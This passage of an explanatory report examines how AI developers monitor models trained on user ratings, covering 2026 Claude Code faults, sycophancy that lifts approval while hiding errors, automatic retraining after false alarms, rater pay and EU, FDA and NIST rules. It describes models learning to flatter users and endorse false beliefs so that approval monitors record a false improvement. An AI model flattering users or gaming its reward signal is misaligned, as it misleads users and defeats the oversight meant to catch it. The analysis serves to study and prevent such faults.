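| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| A bug kept deleting Claude Code's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
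| An instruction limited the length of Claude Code's replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The first fault initially affected only 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. If, for illustration, the fault had doubled the thumbs-down rate of affected replies from 2 to 4 percent, confirming the rise in the overall rate would have taken about 12 million ratings per group at the initial share and about 33,000 at the peak.

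Averaging over requests also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message affected. A count of users with repeated bad replies might have revealed the problem sooner.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but staff did not at first connect them with the traffic change made that day.

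The company then promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and related products but not the underlying service for developers, so tests that called the model directly would not have found them. Staff had trouble reproducing the deletion bug because two unrelated experiments hid it. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers discovered its effect only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

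In both years, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Yet Anthropic says it was able to find the 2026 faults because users sent reports or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. An example of a model forgetting what it had just done gives an engineer something to investigate, which a small rise in thumbs-down ratings does not. The company has since promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might reduce quality.

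### Why the training signal cannot check itself

Users could report these faults because they disliked the results. Monitoring is harder when training has taught a model a fault that users enjoy. Suppose an update makes more answers wrong, which lowers approval by 1 percentage point because users notice only some of the errors. The update also makes the model more flattering, which raises approval by 4 points. A monitor that tracks approval would record a 3-point improvement, and collecting more ratings would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

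However, if the training signal is a reward model's prediction, users' real behaviour can expose the reward model's mistakes, as it did with version 12 of Meta's social chat model.

Users may come to regret acting on a model's advice, so asking them for a second rating a week later could expose some faults that the first rating rewarded. A sudden large rise in approval can also be a warning, but it doesn't show whether the model has become more useful or just more pleasing.

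Users can also complain in words, and user feedback after the GPT-4o rollout helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days. The argument therefore applies only to the signal used in training, not to everything users say. If a developer starts rewarding the model for receiving fewer complaints, the number of complaints is no longer an independent check either.

A developer therefore needs at least one measure whose errors have a different cause, such as a sycophancy test on questions with known answers. Using both measures also helps to identify the cause of a change.

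| Likely cause | Approval of new replies | Score on known-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model improved | Rises | Rises |
| It flatters more and corrects less | Rises | Falls |
| It corrects users more often | Falls | Rises |
| Users bring harder requests | Falls | Stays the same |
| A fault affects all replies | Falls | Falls |

An AI judge that supplied the training rewards is not independent, and anchor items can't reveal a bias that raters have had from the start.

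A test also becomes less independent as developers use it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target, as a major challenge. This can happen even when developers use a test only to choose between versions of a model. If ten versions are equally good and the test has a random error of 1 point, the highest-scoring version will appear about 1.5 points better than average. Developers can slow this process by keeping some tests out of both training and version selection, and by regularly writing new questions.

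### Retraining after an alarm

Some pipelines retrain the model automatically when a monitor detects a drop in performance. This makes matters worse if faulty data caused the alarm.

Suppose a redesigned app places the thumbs-down button where people often hit it by accident while scrolling through long answers. The thumbs-down rate rises, the alarm goes off, and the pipeline retrains on the new ratings. The next model writes shorter answers, so people scroll less and hit the button less often. The rate returns to normal and the monitor records a successful repair, although the answers had not caused the rise and are now less complete. Comparing the new model with the old one before release would not reveal the mistake if the comparison used the same ratings.

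In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) measured how unnecessary resets affect the error of small predictive models. They generated streams of 1,000 examples with one sudden change near the middle and tested three kinds of model with three drift detectors, including ADWIN. The models learned continuously and restarted from scratch after each alarm. In 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, runs with more false alarms had significantly higher error. The opposite was true in two, both with ADWIN.

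Correct alarms did not always help either. Resetting the model clearly helped when the change was severe, but in one dataset with a mild change, runs in which the detector found the change had higher error than runs with no detector, where the model kept learning. The size of this effect may differ for language models, because one retrained from a saved version loses much less than a model that starts from scratch.

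Vaquet and Hinder also describe a case that closely resembles rater drift, in which new labels become noisier while the right answers stay the same. A detector correctly flags the change in the data, but what the model learned earlier is still valid, and updating the model on the noisier labels can make it worse.

When an alarm goes off, stopping automatic releases is a better response than starting training. Staff can first rerun the fixed prompts on the current model. If the answers haven't changed, the cause is more likely to be the users, the raters or the way the product records ratings. Staff can then check for recent changes to the app, the guidelines or the rater pool, and have independent raters judge a sample of the new data. If retraining still seems right, the new model should also pass tests on data collected before the alarm, which a fault in the latest ratings can't have affected.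 If the right answers have changed, experts will need to update those tests first.

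## Responsibility for the pipeline: staff, contractors and law

When a monitor finds a fault, somebody has to trace its cause and decide whether to withdraw the model. In a large company, one team may write the raters' guidelines, another set the reward weights, a third run the release tests and a fourth watch product figures such as daily use. Outside firms supply many of the ratings. Each group can do its job well and still miss a fault caused by the way their work combines.

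### Changes that look harmless alone

In the earlier example, raters preferred the endorsing answer 55 percent of the time, and training at β = 5 raised a model's endorsement of false beliefs from 1 to 2.7 percent. Suppose the ratings team then revises its guidelines and the raters' preference rises to 60 percent, while the training team doubles β to 10. Either change alone brings the endorsement rate to about 7 percent. Together they bring it to 37 percent, because training multiplies the reward gap by β. A manager who added the two increases would expect about 11 percent.

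The same thing can happen between companies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' surgical risk, and its scores feed a tool that advises on anaesthetic and another that sets alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The other vendors tested their tools on the old scores, so those tools can get worse even though nobody has changed them.

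A developer therefore has to test the merged version and be able to remove each change. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, which is too many to train, but leaving out one change at a time takes only five extra models. This method fails when two changes each cause the same fault, since removing only one leaves the fault in place.

### Records and the authority to stop a release

Staff can trace a fault only if they recorded the state of the pipeline before it appeared.

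| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Guideline version and date for each rating | Did the rating standard change? |
| Rater code, vendor, pay scheme and time limit | Did the pool or its working conditions change? |
| Reward weights and reward model version for each run | Did training start to favour another kind of response? |
| Source of each training example, including the model version | Did an old habit return through reused responses? |
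| Versions of the release tests and AI judges | Did the model change, or the measurement? |
| Who approved the release, and which warnings they had seen | Did someone overrule a doubt, and why? |

Rao and colleagues report that logs are hard to combine when a system runs across many machines, and that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information. Logs of users' activity may also contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent.

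Someone whose targets do not depend on the launch should also have the authority to act on a warning. OpenAI revised its launch process so that testers' doubts can block a release, but this helps only if managers accept the delay. In workshops held by Rao and colleagues, participants described a "move fast and break things" mindset even in high-risk fields, and some were unsure what anyone should do once a monitor detects an anomaly.

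A fast response matters most in an automated pipeline. If the pipeline releases a new version every five hours, it will release four more while staff take a day to decide what to do. The engineer on duty should therefore be able to pause releases alone, though restarting them could require a second person. Restoring the old model is not enough if the faulty reward stays in place or ratings of the faulty model's replies stay in the training data, because the next cycle can bring the fault back.

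### The contractors who supply the ratings

Raters usually work for a vendor, so a developer may not know how much they earn or how long they have for each task. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling texts for OpenAI, including detailed descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Their employer, Sama, ended the work months early. This was safety labelling for a tool that detects toxic text, rather than preference rating.

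In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the *Guardian* on people who rated the output of Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic, work that is closer to the ratings used in RLHF. One rater had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, and the time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15. Some raters saw violent or sexual material without having been told the job would involve it. The same month, Bansal reported in *Wired* that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and conditions.

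The effect of such conditions on the data mostly has to be inferred. Raters told the *Guardian* that they doubted the quality of their own rushed work, but nobody has published a measurement of how much worse the ratings became. Reading two 500-word responses takes about four minutes, so a 15-minute limit leaves roughly eleven for checking facts and deciding, which may be enough for a recipe but far too little for a medical question.

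Paying raters by the task gives them a reason to hurry. At $2 a comparison, a rater who spends 15 minutes on each earns $8 an hour, while one who spends 10 minutes earns $12. If a vendor monitors agreement and drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues, the rest have a reason to guess the majority's answer, and agreement will rise whether or not accuracy does. High turnover changes the pool of raters. The rater-state hypothesis, that strain makes raters favour comforting replies, remains untested.

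A developer could test several of these effects directly by randomly assigning raters to hourly or per-task pay, giving both groups the same anchor items, and comparing their choices with those of experts who had no time limit. Contracts can also require the vendor to give notice before it changes pay, time limits or the pool of raters. Otherwise the developer will see the ratings shift without knowing that the vendor changed anything.

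### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service.

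Article 15(4) of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It defines these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must develop the systems in a way that removes or minimises the risk of such loops, and must address any that occur with suitable measures. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, also published by the institute, the rule exists because biases of this kind tend to grow gradually. The article sets no numerical limit and prescribes no test.

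It is less clear which systems "continue to learn". Recital 128 describes such learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. A hiring tool that adjusts itself after every recruiter's click clearly fits this description. If the company instead collects the clicks, retrains the tool in-house and has staff approve each new version, a lawyer could argue that the released system does not learn, even though the feedback loop is the same. The broader duty in Article 15(1), to perform consistently throughout the system's life, covers both cases.

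Article 72 applies to providers of all high-risk systems, whether or not the systems keep learning. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would cover the hospital example. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the technical documentation must include a written plan for it.

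An amendment to the EU AI Act changed the timetable on 27 July 2026 (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties in Article 15 now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, so it does not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in Chapter IX, although many summaries treat all high-risk duties as postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records that monitoring became a duty on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, which is earlier than under the original timetable.

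That early start may have little practical effect, because the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans. The template will be voluntary, whereas the original Act provided for a binding one.

The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment does not settle whether repeated retraining on new feedback counts as a significant change in design.

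### When a retrained system needs a new assessment

A provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider set them out at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, a company that updates its model every five hours would need more than 30 assessments a week.

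CERRE lists "post-training on new human feedback" among the changes that could affect compliance, and discusses a retailer that retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The retraining is routine, but it may change the tool's accuracy across demographic groups. Whether that requires a new assessment depends on what the provider anticipated in the first one, so providers have an incentive to define the first assessment's scope broadly.

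For most Annex III uses, including hiring, providers assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. A provider can therefore write the limits for its future updates and decide whether it has stayed within them, although the authorities can check later.

### How the FDA approves updates in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A significant change to a device normally requires a further application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker can get certain future changes approved together with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the idea to a 2019 FDA proposal and its legal basis to a 2022 law. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

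Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The table gives an invented example for software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain up to twice a year on X-rays from scanner types already approved, to reduce false alarms |
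| Method | Radiologists label new X-rays without seeing the software's answer; the new version must find at least 90 percent of 500 collapsed lungs in a fixed test set and raise fewer false alarms than the old one |
| Impact | The average could hide a decline in one group, so the maker also reports results by age, sex and hospital, and keeps the old version if any group does worse |

Hiding the software's answer from the radiologists prevents a feedback loop in which its mistakes influence the labels for the next version. The maker needs no new application if it stays within the plan, according to MedPath's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In this example, teaching the software to detect pneumonia would fall outside the plan.

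A version can still pass or fail by chance. One that truly finds 92 percent of collapsed lungs would fail the 90 percent test about one time in 25, and one that finds only 88 percent would pass about one time in ten. If a maker tested enough of these weaker versions on the same 500 cases, one would eventually pass. A careful plan therefore also limits the number of attempts or requires new test cases.

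*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans. They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

### US work on monitoring

The US standards agency, NIST, has so far described the problems of monitoring AI without setting rules for it. The report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, the service it runs on, its interaction with people, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. It lists feedback loops between people and AI among the topics that lack research, and quotes a workshop participant who called them a factor "we're not thinking about enough".

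Participants also questioned whether outsiders can trust a company's monitoring of its own compliance. They saw few incentives for companies to report incidents, since doing so may reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits. The report does not require anyone to remove these obstacles.

### Which rules reach a chatbot trained on user reactions

| Approach | Who has to follow it | What it does about retraining | General chatbot covered? |
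|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4) | Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning | Requires them to limit biased feedback loops | No |
| Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Requires monitoring for the system's whole life | No |
| FDA change plan | Device makers that choose to have one | Approves planned updates in advance | No |
| NIST report | Nobody | Describes open problems in monitoring | Yes, but only as advice |

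A general chatbot such as ChatGPT comes under the high-risk rules if someone gives it a listed purpose, not merely because millions of people use it. A company that uses a chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants, for instance, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then help that company comply, unless the maker has clearly ruled out such uses. CERRE finds the legal position much less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary assistant to summarise applicants' CVs. Similarly, the FDA's rules apply only if the chatbot counts as a medical device.

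The 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including the leading chatbots. The office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its records, impose fines and have a system withdrawn from the market. But these powers are for enforcing the Act's existing duties, and Article 15(4) imposes none for ordinary chatbots. The amendment allows chatbot makers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data to look for serious biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs, but explicitly doesn't require them to look.

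In Europe, the Digital Services Act may be the law most likely to cover a feedback-trained chatbot. If a chatbot is part of a very large online platform, or qualifies as one itself, the platform's duties to assess risks, reduce them and undergo audits apply first. This could cover an assistant built into a social network, like the one Meta trained on heart reactions. But these general duties do not specifically require a company to test whether its training rewards flattery.

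Even a law that covered chatbots would be hard to apply to unexpected habits, because a change plan has to list its changes in advance, and no company would have listed talk of goblins. A more workable plan would specify the tests that every new version has to pass, including one for sycophancy, and leave the changes themselves open.

### Criticism of cost and gaps

Complaints about cost led to the EU's delay. According to the amendment's preamble, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". CERRE warns in a paper that a low threshold for high-risk use would turn many ordinary business users into providers with full legal duties. CERRE's members, which include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to, although CERRE says the views are the author's alone. Rao and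 colleagues also heard that companies may skip monitoring because of its cost, particularly where people have to review the results.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and others, argues that the Act relies too heavily on older product-safety laws and so neglects AI-specific risks when it classifies systems. Finck (2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness rules, which include the feedback-loop clause.

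Both kinds of criticism apply to A/B tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE points out that if every trial on users counted as a market release, companies that update often would face a heavy burden. If none did, a company could test new versions on the public without meeting the Act's requirements.
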